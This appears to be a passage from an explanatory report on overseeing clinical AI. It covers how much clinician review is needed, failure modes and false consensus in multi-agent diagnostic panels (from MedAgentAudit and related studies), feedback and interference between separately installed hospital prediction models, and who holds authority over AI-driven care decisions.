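The simplest response to a shortage of staff is to calculate how much staff time the reviews will need before buying the software. Pfeffer himself recommends this, and would include the staff needed for the treatment that follows. Jefferson Health, in Philadelphia, built an AI tool that searches old MRI scans for missed neurological conditions, but its team is too small for the number of patients the tool finds. A clinic that can't staff the reviews can also limit the AI to fewer patients. This is unwelcome where patients would otherwise get no appointment at all, so the calculation should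 include the harm done by waiting.

Naito argues that the need for review depends on the absolute number of failures, so a more accurate AI does not necessarily need less review. If the clinic's AI halves its error rate to 1% but its caseload doubles to 600 a day, it still makes 6 serious errors a day, and reviewers with 2 minutes per case would miss 3.6 of them instead of 1.8. Naito is right about the workload but leaves out the 300 extra patients. The larger service may still do less harm if clinicians would have made more mistakes with those patients than the AI does, or if nobody would have seen them.

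One compromise is for clinicians to approve each output that commits a patient to something, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, and to review a random sample of the rest. This fits Pfeffer's point about action and the tiers Reid and colleagues propose. It depends on sorting outputs correctly, and a summary that omits an allergy can harm a patient as much as a bad prescription.

Reviewers who check every case can also introduce errors into good drafts, which the staffing sum leaves out. Of the 300 daily cases, 294 have no serious error. If reviewers introduce a serious error into 1% of these, they add 2.9 errors a day. At a 70% catch rate they remove 4.2, so patients still benefit. At 40% they remove only 2.4, and the review does more harm than good. A clinic can check whether review is helping by having independent clinicians rate a sample of cases before and after review, as Vedadi and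 colleagues did.

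## Several AI agents deliberating on one case

Guardrailed AMIE divided its work among three AI agents before a physician saw the case. In a *multi-agent system* like this, several AI agents exchange messages or divide a task. Medical researchers have built two main designs. In a simulated panel, agents play different specialists, give opinions on the same case, discuss them and settle on one answer. Tiered Agentic Oversight is a panel arranged as a hierarchy. In an orchestrated system, a coordinating agent splits the work into parts, gives each part to a specialised agent and combines the results.

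Researchers have studied dividing a task among agents more than having agents vote on it. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 36% of clinical multi-agent studies used a supervising agent that delegates, and 45% used a sequence in which each agent passes its output to the next. Only 9% had several agents do the same task and then combined their answers.

### One patient in two designs

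Suppose a 72-year-old woman sees her GP about a headache that began three weeks ago. She has told the nurse that her jaw aches when she chews. These symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if treatment comes too late.

In a panel, one agent assigns the roles of neurologist, general practitioner and rheumatologist to three other agents, which are often the same language model with different instructions. The three first analyse the case separately. The neurology and general practice agents answer "tension headache", while the rheumatology agent answers "giant cell arteritis" because of the jaw pain. Another agent merges the three opinions into a report that favours tension headache. The three agents review the report, and the rheumatology agent accepts it. The GP then reads that the panel agrees on tension headache, in a paragraph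 that may not mention the jaw pain.

Panels differ in how they reach the final answer. In ReConcile, the agents read each other's answers and explanations and then vote, with more weight given to the votes of more confident agents. In HealthcareAgent, separate reviewers check a preliminary analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.

In an orchestrated system, the coordinating agent assigns one agent to search the patient's record and another to extract her blood results. A third compares the findings with a guideline on dangerous headaches, and a fourth calculates a steroid dose. The GP sees a warning about giant cell arteritis, the evidence for it and the proposed dose. However, if the first agent misses the nurse's note, no other agent will search for it, and the GP may see a reassuring report instead.

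### Divided labour and second opinions

Dividing a task lets each agent concentrate on one part of it. An organisation can easily confuse this with getting a second opinion, where two agents answer the same question so that one can catch the other's mistake.

Suppose a diagnosis takes three steps, a different agent does each one, and each is right 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result and the errors are independent, the system is right 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. Adding a fourth such step would lower this to 81%. If three three-step systems worked independently on the same case, at least two would be right 94% of the time, but this would take three times the work.

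The Mount Sinai workload study, published in *npj Health Systems* in March 2026, tested the benefit of dividing labour by comparing one all-purpose agent with a coordinating agent and several specialised ones. The tasks included finding patient information, extracting data and calculating medication doses, with up to 80 at once. According to Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, the single agent's accuracy fell to 16% at 80 tasks, and it used up to 65 times as much computing as the coordinated system. The hospital describes the coordinated system's performance as steady but gives no accuracy figure for it, so some decline is possible.

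The result is good evidence that one agent can have too much to do at once, but not that agents correct each other, because the specialised agents did different tasks. Giving a single agent one task at a time might also have prevented some of the decline. The study used simulated workloads, and the team plans to test the system with real-time patient data.

The coordinated system also logged which tool each agent used and what the tool returned. For the headache patient, such a log could show the GP that the record search had found no mention of jaw pain. The GP could then read the nurse's note or ask the patient.

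A multi-agent system can perform poorly even when each of its agents performs well. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports tests on 2,400 real cases of four abdominal conditions, including appendicitis. The researchers split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing among possible diagnoses. Systems with a specialised model for each task generally did better than a single model. But a system built from the best component for each task was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a top multi-agent system. A hospital therefore has to test the whole system, even if every agent has passed its own test.

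*Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* found that dividing the work among agents reliably improved detection of warning signs only when the agents' instructions followed clinical guidelines. Small and medium-sized language models gained most. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* considers such designs easiest to justify when the evidence comes from sources that one validated model can't combine, each step depends on the last, and a person can inspect the evidence.

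### What MedAgentAudit found

Panels of AI agents are meant to provide second opinions, so their value depends on whether the agents check the case and each other's claims. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedAgentAudit, a method for finding failures in the agents' discussions as well as in their final answers.

The researchers collected 3,600 logs from six multi-agent systems, including ReConcile and HealthcareAgent. A language model labelled the failures in 720 of these logs, and two clinical experts grouped its labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently checked another 360 logs. They agreed well on which failures were present (average kappa 0.76) and found no new types.

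For the main audit, the researchers used six sets of multiple-choice questions, three based on text and three on medical images. They ran each of the six systems on 100 questions from each set, once with each of four language models, which made 14,400 cases. All the agents in a system used the same model during a run. A separate AI auditor looked for failures at fixed points in the discussion without changing it.

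| Failure | What the auditor looked for | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | A claim that the text or image does not support | 16.63% |
| Ignored source | An answer that makes no use of the image or text in question | 4.59% |
| Wrong specialist | A role that does not suit the question | 22.71% |
| Generic reasoning | A "specialist" who offers no specialist reasoning | 42.73% |
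| Repeated view | An agent that restates its first view without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| Unresolved conflict | Incompatible claims that the discussion leaves standing | 9.33% |
| Authority bias | A conclusion that relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.76% |
| Suppressed minority | A correct minority view that loses to a wrong majority | 5.11% |
| Neglected contradiction | Agreement on an answer for incompatible reasons | 5.48% |
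| Self-contradiction | A conclusion that changes between rounds although the case has not | 18.53% |

A failure counts once per case, however often it occurs. Some rates cover only the cases in which the failure was possible. For example, the rate for choosing the wrong specialists covers only cases handled by systems that choose their own.

The 98.42% figure overstates the problem because it counts every case in which even one agent repeated itself once, and repetition is reasonable when the agent was right the first time. Counted by step, the rate was 86.89%. Still, the agents seldom went back to the evidence, so their continued agreement in later rounds does little to confirm their conclusions.

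Authority bias is harder to excuse in these systems than in a hospital, where a radiologist has years of extra training in reading scans. The "radiologist" and "surgeon" in a panel are the same model with different instructions. In one case, the summarising agent followed the radiology agent's reading of a pelvic CT even though two other specialist agents disagreed. Authority bias appeared in 35% of first-round summaries, 63% of second-round summaries and 69% of third-round summaries. Longer discussion may not have caused all of that rise, because some systems stop when the agents agree, leaving only the disputed cases for later rounds.

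The 5.11% rate for suppressed minorities probably understates how often correct dissenters are suppressed, because it includes cases where all the agents agreed or every dissenter was wrong. In second- and third-round summaries and decisions, the rate was 17% to 19%. In one brain scan case, a minority correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the summary kept the majority's view that they were normal.

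An early misreading can also spread to every agent. In a case about a pathology image, one agent chose the right answer but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the panel unanimously settled on a wrong answer. More discussion could not help much because the agents were all relying on the same mistaken description.

### How reliable the auditor was

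Zhu and colleagues checked the auditor against clinical experts on 400 steps. For each type of failure, they chose 20 steps the auditor had flagged and 20 it had not. Three experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority view counted as correct. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps.

The paper reports an average sensitivity of 96.5%, but that figure depends on half of the sample being flagged. Suppose the auditor flags 50 of 1,000 steps. At the measured error rates, about 38 of those flags would be right and the auditor would miss about 28 failures in the other 950 steps, so it would find only 57% of the failures. This estimate is rough because it rests on six missed failures and an average across all ten types, but it suggests that the audit could undercount rare failures.

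The auditor was less reliable on invented findings and generic reasoning than on wrong specialists. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often (average kappa 0.63). The rates in the table are therefore more useful for showing which failures are common than for comparing systems that differ by a few points.

### Whether discussion improves the answer

The six systems did not reliably beat a single model given the same questions. Zhu and colleagues found gains in some combinations of model and question set, but many scores dropped where the single model already did well. Each combination was tested on only 100 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

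Other benchmarks also found modest gains, but the agent systems needed considerably more computation and time. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026), they processed more than ten times as much text as the comparison models and took more than twice as long. Safeguards within the systems filtered out 89.9% of invented claims, but such claims remained common. The radiology review reports better results from controlled experiments, in which cross-checking by several agents, combined with a search of outside sources, cut invented claims from 8–15% of outputs to nearly zero. Those experiments used synthetic or selected cases, and the combined result does not separate the effect of cross-checking from that of the search.

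The older evidence for combining models is more favourable, but the models did not discuss the cases with each other. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024) had four models from different companies each list five diagnoses for each of 200 written cases. They then used a fixed rule to combine the lists by rank, much as Zöller and colleagues later did, but with equal weights. They counted an answer as correct if the true diagnosis was among the top five.

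| Number of models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One | 59.0% |
| Two | 69.1% |
| Three | 75.3% |
| Four | 78.0% |

Much of this gain comes from comparing groups with an average that includes weak models. GPT-4 alone reached 72.0%, and combining all four models added 6 points. Adding a weak model could also lower the score. Google's PaLM 2 scored 66.0% alone and 64.5% when combined with Cohere's Command, which scored 39.5% alone. But the three models other than GPT-4 reached 70.0% together, nearly matching GPT-4 alone.

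Barabucci and colleagues suggest that the gain arises because models tend to give the same good answers but make different mistakes. This was plausible for the models of that time but is a less safe assumption for newer ones.

### Different models, the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other.

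The same problem can affect an AI auditor. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. MedAgentAudit's auditor used Gemini-3-Flash, which also ran some of the panels, so the auditor may have missed misreadings it shared with those panels.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested voting more directly, by giving 200 text questions on radiology to four teams of three models. When the models had no outside sources, all three members of a team chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average. If each model had been wrong on 20% of questions and their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on less than 1%. The teams were also less accurate, on average, than their best member.

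Giving every model the same passages from a radiology website raised the average rate of shared wrong answers slightly, to 6.5%. For one team of large models, the rate rose from 7% to 9%. That team was wrong on 13% of questions overall, so about 70% of its mistakes were unanimous, and a clinician who checked only the questions on which the models disagreed would have missed those mistakes.

Giving the models better evidence helped far more than adding votes. When a clinician wrote a short explanation for each question, the average accuracy of the 34 models in the study rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinician knew the correct answers, so a hospital could not expect the same gain, but the result is a reason to improve the information the models receive before adding more models.

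Shared errors are also common outside medicine. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the correct answer lost the vote on 14.1% of questions.

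### What a unanimous panel tells a clinician

Unanimity among agents is evidence that their answer is correct, but its strength depends on how they reached it and how hard the case is. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had one small language model answer each question eight times. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched for 59% of questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert questions, all eight matched for 29% of questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

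Larger models would probably do better, and eight answers from one model are a poor substitute for a panel. But each MedAgentAudit panel also used a single model, assigned to different roles. When such a panel is unanimous, a clinician should treat the result as one opinion until tests on similar cases show that it deserves more weight.

The number of rounds needed to reach agreement also matters. When the answers in Wang and colleagues' system did not agree at once, it searched for evidence and tried again. Final answers reached only in the fourth round were wrong 58% of the time. A final display of "8 out of 8 agree" would look the same for these answers as for ones agreed immediately. In later rounds, the system's instructions also told the model to reduce its uncertainty, which encouraged agreement whether or not the answer was right.

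Wang and colleagues then challenged the unanimous answers by retrieving documents that supported other options and asking the model to answer again. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. This difference is useful, but most wrong answers did not change. At those rates, about 11% to 12% of the unchanged answers to the exam questions would be wrong, compared with 13.4% before the challenge.

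A combined test did better. It also compared the reasons behind the eight answers, since a shared mistake may come with eight different justifications. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous exam questions, with 9.0% wrong, and would have referred the rest to a clinician. Whether a 9% error rate is acceptable depends on how the answers will be used. The study tested only multiple-choice questions.

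A clinician who independently reaches the panel's answer has more reason to be confident in it, but both could still be making the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that language models learn from medical text written by people and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. In the headache example, both the GP and the panel might settle on tension headache because it is so much more common.

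### Showing the dissent

Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians how the agents voted, why any dissented, what changed between rounds and which contradictions remain. They also advise checking the agents' factual claims against the original record or image. For the headache patient, a short display could cover most of this.

| Item | What the GP sees |
|---|---|
| First answers | Two for tension headache, one for giant cell arteritis |
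| Reason for dissent | Jaw pain on chewing, with a link to the nurse's note |
| What changed | The dissenting agent accepted the majority view in round two and gave no new evidence |
| Still missing | Blood tests for inflammation |
| Independence | One language model in three roles, all using the same record |

The first answers matter most, because the agents gave them before they could influence each other. The third row shows the GP that the dissenting agent gave way before its concern had been answered. The GP can then order the blood tests or start treatment without reading the whole discussion.

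Wang and colleagues' system would send clinicians a similar record with each case it refers to them, and the documents it used to challenge the answer. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether clinicians find such records useful. Showing every disagreement could also overwhelm the GP with unlikely diagnoses. One option is to show a minority view prominently only when the condition is dangerous and treatable, and keep other minority views in the log. The GP would then see giant cell arteritis even if two of the three agents had rejected it.

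## Separately installed AI systems acting on the same patients

A hospital may have AI systems that different departments bought at different times and that never communicate, unlike the agents in a multi-agent system, which are designed to exchange messages. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) describes a radiology department with an image model, an emergency department with a triage score and an operations team with scheduling software, while executives struggle to find out which AI systems the hospital has. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda work for a technology company and are proposing a platform to fix this, so their account illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

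Two AI systems that exchange no data can still affect each other through the patient. If one leads a doctor to treat someone, the treatment can change the outcome that the other was predicting. Assessing each system separately may miss this risk. It is an exception to the claim in *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* that risks remain contained as long as algorithms operate in isolation. The paper argues that problems are more likely when algorithms have to exchange data.

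### How one system changes another's results

Suppose a hospital's kidney department uses model B to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In one month B flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop it under usual care. Its *precision*, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 40%. The emergency department then installs model A, a sepsis alert. A's alerts lead to earlier treatment, which prevents 15 of the 40 injuries.

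| | Before model A | With model A |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged by B | 100 | 100 |
| Injuries among them | 40 | 25 |
| Injuries that B did not flag | 10 | 10 |
| B's apparent precision | 40% | 25% |
| B's apparent sensitivity | 80% | 71% |

B's predictions have not changed, and the patients are better off. But the kidney department sees only that B now raises 75 apparent false alarms instead of 60. If the department responds by raising B's threshold, B may miss some of the 25 patients whom A's alerts did not help.

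Retraining B causes a different problem. In the new records, patients like these have a 25% risk of kidney injury, so the retrained model estimates their risk at about 25%. That estimate is correct while A is in use. If the hospital later replaces A, or staff start to ignore it, the real risk returns to 40% while B still shows 25%. With an alert threshold of 30%, B would then flag none of these patients.

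A can also change the data that B receives. Fluids raise a patient's blood pressure, so a score based on blood pressure may improve while the infection persists. Changes in record-keeping can also affect the data. In *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* (Becker's Hospital Review), Gena Lawday, chief quality officer of UVA Community Health, warned that models may lose accuracy as documentation habits adapt to AI. For example, a tool that drafts clinical notes could change the wording that another model relies on. These effects are hard to trace because ordinary events can also reduce accuracy. Scientific American gives the example of a hospital switching lab providers.

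### The Mount Sinai simulation

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated these effects using records of 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, and the earlier preprint gives the detailed figures.

The researchers assumed that staff acted on some of a model's correct warnings and prevented the outcome. They then changed the records to match, so a patient who had died was now recorded as a survivor with the same warning signs. In the first two scenarios, they set each model's threshold to catch 90% of outcomes, so any loss of performance mainly meant more false alarms.

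| Scenario | What the researchers simulated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it on the changed records | Specificity fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining, with 5% of correct warnings preventing a death |
| Sequential use | A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58% with 5% of correct warnings preventing an injury, and to 54% with 50% |
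| Simultaneous use | Both models are in use at once | Effective accuracy fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death when staff acted on 75% of warnings |

The sequential scenario is closest to the problem of separate departments. Of the 1,074 deaths in the mortality model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented an injury, 185 of these patients were recorded as survivors instead. The mortality model therefore learned from many patients who had arrived with dangerous signs and survived. It raised about 460 false alarms per 1,000 survivors, instead of 370.

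ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published ranges as relative losses: 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining, 8% to 15% in sequential use, and 1% to 28% of effective accuracy in simultaneous use. The 39% comes from a single round, and averaged over all rounds, with the same 5% of warnings preventing a death, specificity fell from 60% to 48%, a relative loss of 20%.

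The result for simultaneous use follows largely from how the researchers defined effective accuracy. They counted a prediction as invalid once staff had acted on another model's prediction for the same patient, although in practice a kidney prediction may still be useful after a doctor has acted on a mortality warning. When staff acted on 75% of warnings, 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions became invalid, and effective accuracy fell by 25% and 28% respectively. When staff acted on 10%, fewer than 1% of predictions became invalid.

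Vaid and colleagues point out that these changes to outcomes affect models that predict future events. A model that detects a fracture on today's X-ray is less affected, because later treatment can't change whether the bone was broken when the image was taken. But a diagnostic tool that moves sicker patients to the front of the queue can change their outcomes, which changes the records that developers use to train other models.

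Since then, researchers have mostly studied the feedback from one model at a time. Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a test for this effect and cites earlier work in which simply retraining on the new outcomes made models worse. Other researchers have proved that feedback can hide harm and developed corrections for it. None of these studies measured interference between two live systems in a hospital, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

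### When an accurate model does harm

A harmful model can look good, just as successful treatment made a good model look bad in the kidney example. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* for the *area under the curve* (AUC), a common measure of accuracy. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

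Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because the model predicts they will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The survival figures below are invented.

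| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly, and withholding treatment makes them do worse. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC improves because the gap between the two groups widens.

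The proof covers a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the new policy gives it only to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC can't fall. If everyone was treated before, the patients who lose the treatment are worse off. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

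In the cancer example, checking the model's *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and observed rates, would have revealed a change, because the model had predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a treatment that helps patients also worsens calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed no outcomes.

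A change in AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on how patients were treated before the AI system was installed. If no one had been taking a preventive drug and high-risk patients now receive it, a fall in AUC is a sign that the drug is working. This assumes that nothing else has changed the outcomes. A second AI system that affects the same patients also changes their outcomes, so the hospital can no longer tell from the AUC whether the first one is helping.

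Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that estimates the chance of survival for patients who might need ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only if the estimate is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients.

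ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save these patients, but the hospital would have no records to show it. Any other mortality model trained on the same records could repeat the low estimate, and doctors might take that as independent confirmation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a broader example, in which a mortality prediction leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can then cause the predicted death.

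### When successful treatment looks like failure

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates how far effective treatment can lower a model's apparent accuracy. The simulation uses a published model and real patient records. It assumes that some flagged patients received treatment they would not otherwise have had, and that this treatment prevented the outcome in some of them.

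The model's true AUC was 0.86 throughout. As the share of patients treated and the share of treatments that worked both approached 100%, its apparent AUC fell to 0.24, worse than random guessing. By then, most of the remaining bad outcomes were among patients the model had not flagged. Real treatments rarely work that well, so 0.24 is an extreme case. But an error in this direction matters because it might lead a hospital to abandon a model whose warnings had been saving patients.

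Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds back the outcomes that the extra treatment prevented. For model B in the kidney example:

corrected precision = (injuries observed + injuries prevented) / patients flagged = (25 + 15) / 100 = 40%

Nobody observes the 15 prevented injuries, so the hospital has to estimate them from how many extra patients received treatment and how much the treatment helped. Treating 50 more of B's flagged patients prevents 15 injuries if treatment lowers each patient's risk by 30 percentage points. If the hospital wrongly believed that the reduction was 40 points, it would estimate 20 prevented injuries and put B's precision at 45%.

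The method can account for another AI system that promotes the same treatment, and it recovered the true accuracy in simulations. But it depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and sicker patients may be more likely to receive treatment for reasons missing from the records. It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, whereas many hospital scores update every few minutes.

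### Accumulated alerts

Several systems together may produce too many alerts, even when each system's alert rate is tolerable. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed. At a large academic centre, the model alerted on 18% of hospital stays and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

Suppose a hospital had three systems, each alerting on 18% of stays. If their alerts were independent, about 45% of stays would have at least one alert. If all three always flagged the same patients, only 18% of stays would have any alerts, and each of those would have three. The total number of alerts would be the same, but independent alerts would spread attention over many more patients, while overlapping alerts would mostly repeat the same warning. A department that tests only its own system would not find out how much its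 alerts overlap with the others.

One alert can also cause another. Model A's alert may lead a doctor to order a blood test. If model B treats that order as a sign of illness, it may raise an alert too, and the nurse then sees two systems that appear to agree.

Interruptive pop-ups were the most common way of delivering alerts in practice, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Hospitals can instead show scores on a dashboard, which interrupts less but is easier to overlook, or rank patients on one shared list. Someone would then have to decide whether a high sepsis score should rank above a high kidney score. A review of sepsis systems, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, found that studies deal inconsistently with basic questions such as who receives an alert and whether the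 workload is manageable.

### Conflicting recommendations

Two systems can also recommend opposite treatments. A sepsis tool may recommend giving fluids to a patient for whom a heart-failure tool recommends restricting them. Each recommendation may be reasonable for its own condition, and the developers may not have considered each other's tools. A nurse or junior doctor who receives both recommendations is likely to notice the conflict first. But if the sepsis alert goes to the nurse and the heart-failure alert to a cardiologist, perhaps nobody will see both.

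Seeing that AI assessments conflict doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that combined an assessment of an image with an assessment of listed attributes. Some also saw the two separate assessments. When the assessments disagreed, participants followed correct advice about 69% of the time and overrode wrong advice about 46% of the time, whether or not they saw them separately. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made participants less likely to override wrong advice. The experiment used two parts of one system, so it is only indirect evidence about separately installed systems.

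Doctors may also find conflicts frustrating. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a single AI system offered some physicians several treatment options. One physician complained that "it is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Only six of the 158 people who left comments raised this theme, so the reaction may not be widespread.

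Cardiologists surveyed in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order more investigations if an AI contradicted their judgment about coronary artery disease. Many would also seek a second opinion. Both responses are sensible but take time, and extra tests can produce findings that trigger further alerts. The survey asked about conflict between a doctor and one AI, so it doesn't show what doctors do when two systems disagree.

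Radiology has a related problem when several companies' algorithms read the same scan. An opinion article in Diagnostic Imaging proposes a "consolidator", software that would combine their outputs and hide those that don't apply, such as a stroke score on a scan taken after an operation. The imaging system's supplier or a specialist firm could build it. The builder would have to decide which algorithm prevails when they disagree and, as with a panel of agents, whether to show clinicians the disagreement.

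### A shared inventory

A hospital can't look for interference between AI systems without knowing which ones it has. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* recommends a central list of approved AI tools and a chief health AI officer who oversees all of them. Assigning responsibility for this work is a decision about authority as well as administration.

Besides listing each system by name, the hospital needs to record what data the system uses, what outcome it predicts, which treatment it may trigger and who receives its alerts. In the kidney example, this record would have shown that both models could influence, or depend on, the same outcome.

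The main objection is the work involved. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and each software update can change how a pair interacts. The inventory can narrow the search to pairs that share a treatment or an outcome, but it can't show how strongly the two systems in a pair affect each other. It also becomes misleading if departments add tools without telling the person who maintains it.

### Logs of predictions and treatments

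Akhil Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that health systems track patients whose care has been influenced by a prediction. The kidney department could use such a log to check whether B's apparent false alarms were for patients who had been treated after an alert from A.

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* supports logging AI outputs, model versions, clinicians' changes and final orders. It also warns that extensive monitoring can threaten privacy, add work and encourage defensive practice. A doctor who expects a manager to examine every ignored alert may order a test just to have a record of responding.

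It's also hard to record influence accurately. A log can show that a nurse opened an alert at 10:02 and that a doctor ordered antibiotics at 10:10, but not whether the doctor had already decided to order them. Asking people for a reason each time would give better information but slow them down, and they may choose whichever option closes the window fastest.

Even an accurate log doesn't make retraining safe. In the Mount Sinai simulation, adding a record of which patients had been treated because of a prediction to the model's data didn't fully restore its performance, and neither did removing those patients. Removing them also leaves fewer examples of the sickest people. Balcarcel and colleagues describe an alternative model that estimates what would happen under a particular treatment. It could estimate the risk of kidney injury with and without early sepsis treatment, but it needs detailed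 data and strong assumptions about why patients received the treatment.

### Withholding predictions from some patients

A hospital could hide a system's output for a random group of patients and see what happens to them. This avoids having to guess which outcomes the system prevented, but those patients may miss a useful warning.

In the kidney example, the hospital would need to withhold A's alerts for about 92 of the patients whom B flags to estimate B's original precision of 40% to within about 10 percentage points. If A's alerts prevent 15 injuries per 100 such patients, about 14 of the 92 would suffer an injury that an alert could have prevented.

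Ansari and colleagues note that withholding a system becomes harder to defend once clinicians rely on it and it is part of standard care. The ethical case for withholding it is stronger before then, when nobody knows whether it helps. A hospital could introduce the system on randomly chosen wards first and compare results there with those on the other wards. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this kind of trial for isolating a model's effect but warn that it can be expensive and take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed.

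### Joint testing before launch

A hospital can run a new system silently alongside its existing ones before showing staff the output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines silent deployment as running a tool on current patients and logging its outputs without using them to guide care. Comparing these logs with the existing systems' alerts would show how often the systems flag the same patients, how often their recommendations conflict, and how many alerts a nurse would receive in a shift.

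In silent testing, nobody acts on the new system's output, so the test can't show how staff would respond or how their treatment would change another model's results. A live test of two systems needs four groups of patients: one with neither system, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Testing every combination of ten systems would take 1,024 groups, so a hospital could run live tests only on the few pairs that matter most.

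Mount Sinai researchers advise developers to simulate each model's updating strategy at every site where the model will be used, according to ACP Internist. The results depend on assumptions about how often staff will follow the alerts and how well treatment will work, and a hospital may not know either before launch.

Some interference is easier to prevent while the systems are in use. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes, so that staff don't act on a score calculated before the treatment. This requires fresh data, which can be costly to collect, and could increase the number of alerts. Software could update the scores in the background and alert staff only when a new score calls for a different action.

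## Roles, authority and responsibility

Someone needs recognised authority to decide what to do when two AI systems give opposite advice about a patient, when a nurse distrusts a risk score, or when a system malfunctions at night. Hospitals often leave this authority to custom. That can work, but it fails when two people each assume that the other has the authority.

### Six rights in a sepsis pathway

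Authority over a decision consists of several rights, and one person rarely needs them all. A person or system may *propose* an action or *decide* on it. Someone may *override* a recommendation before anyone acts on it, *stop* a treatment or system that is already running, or *reverse* a decision that others have carried out. Someone also has to *audit* past decisions by examining the records to find out what went wrong or right.

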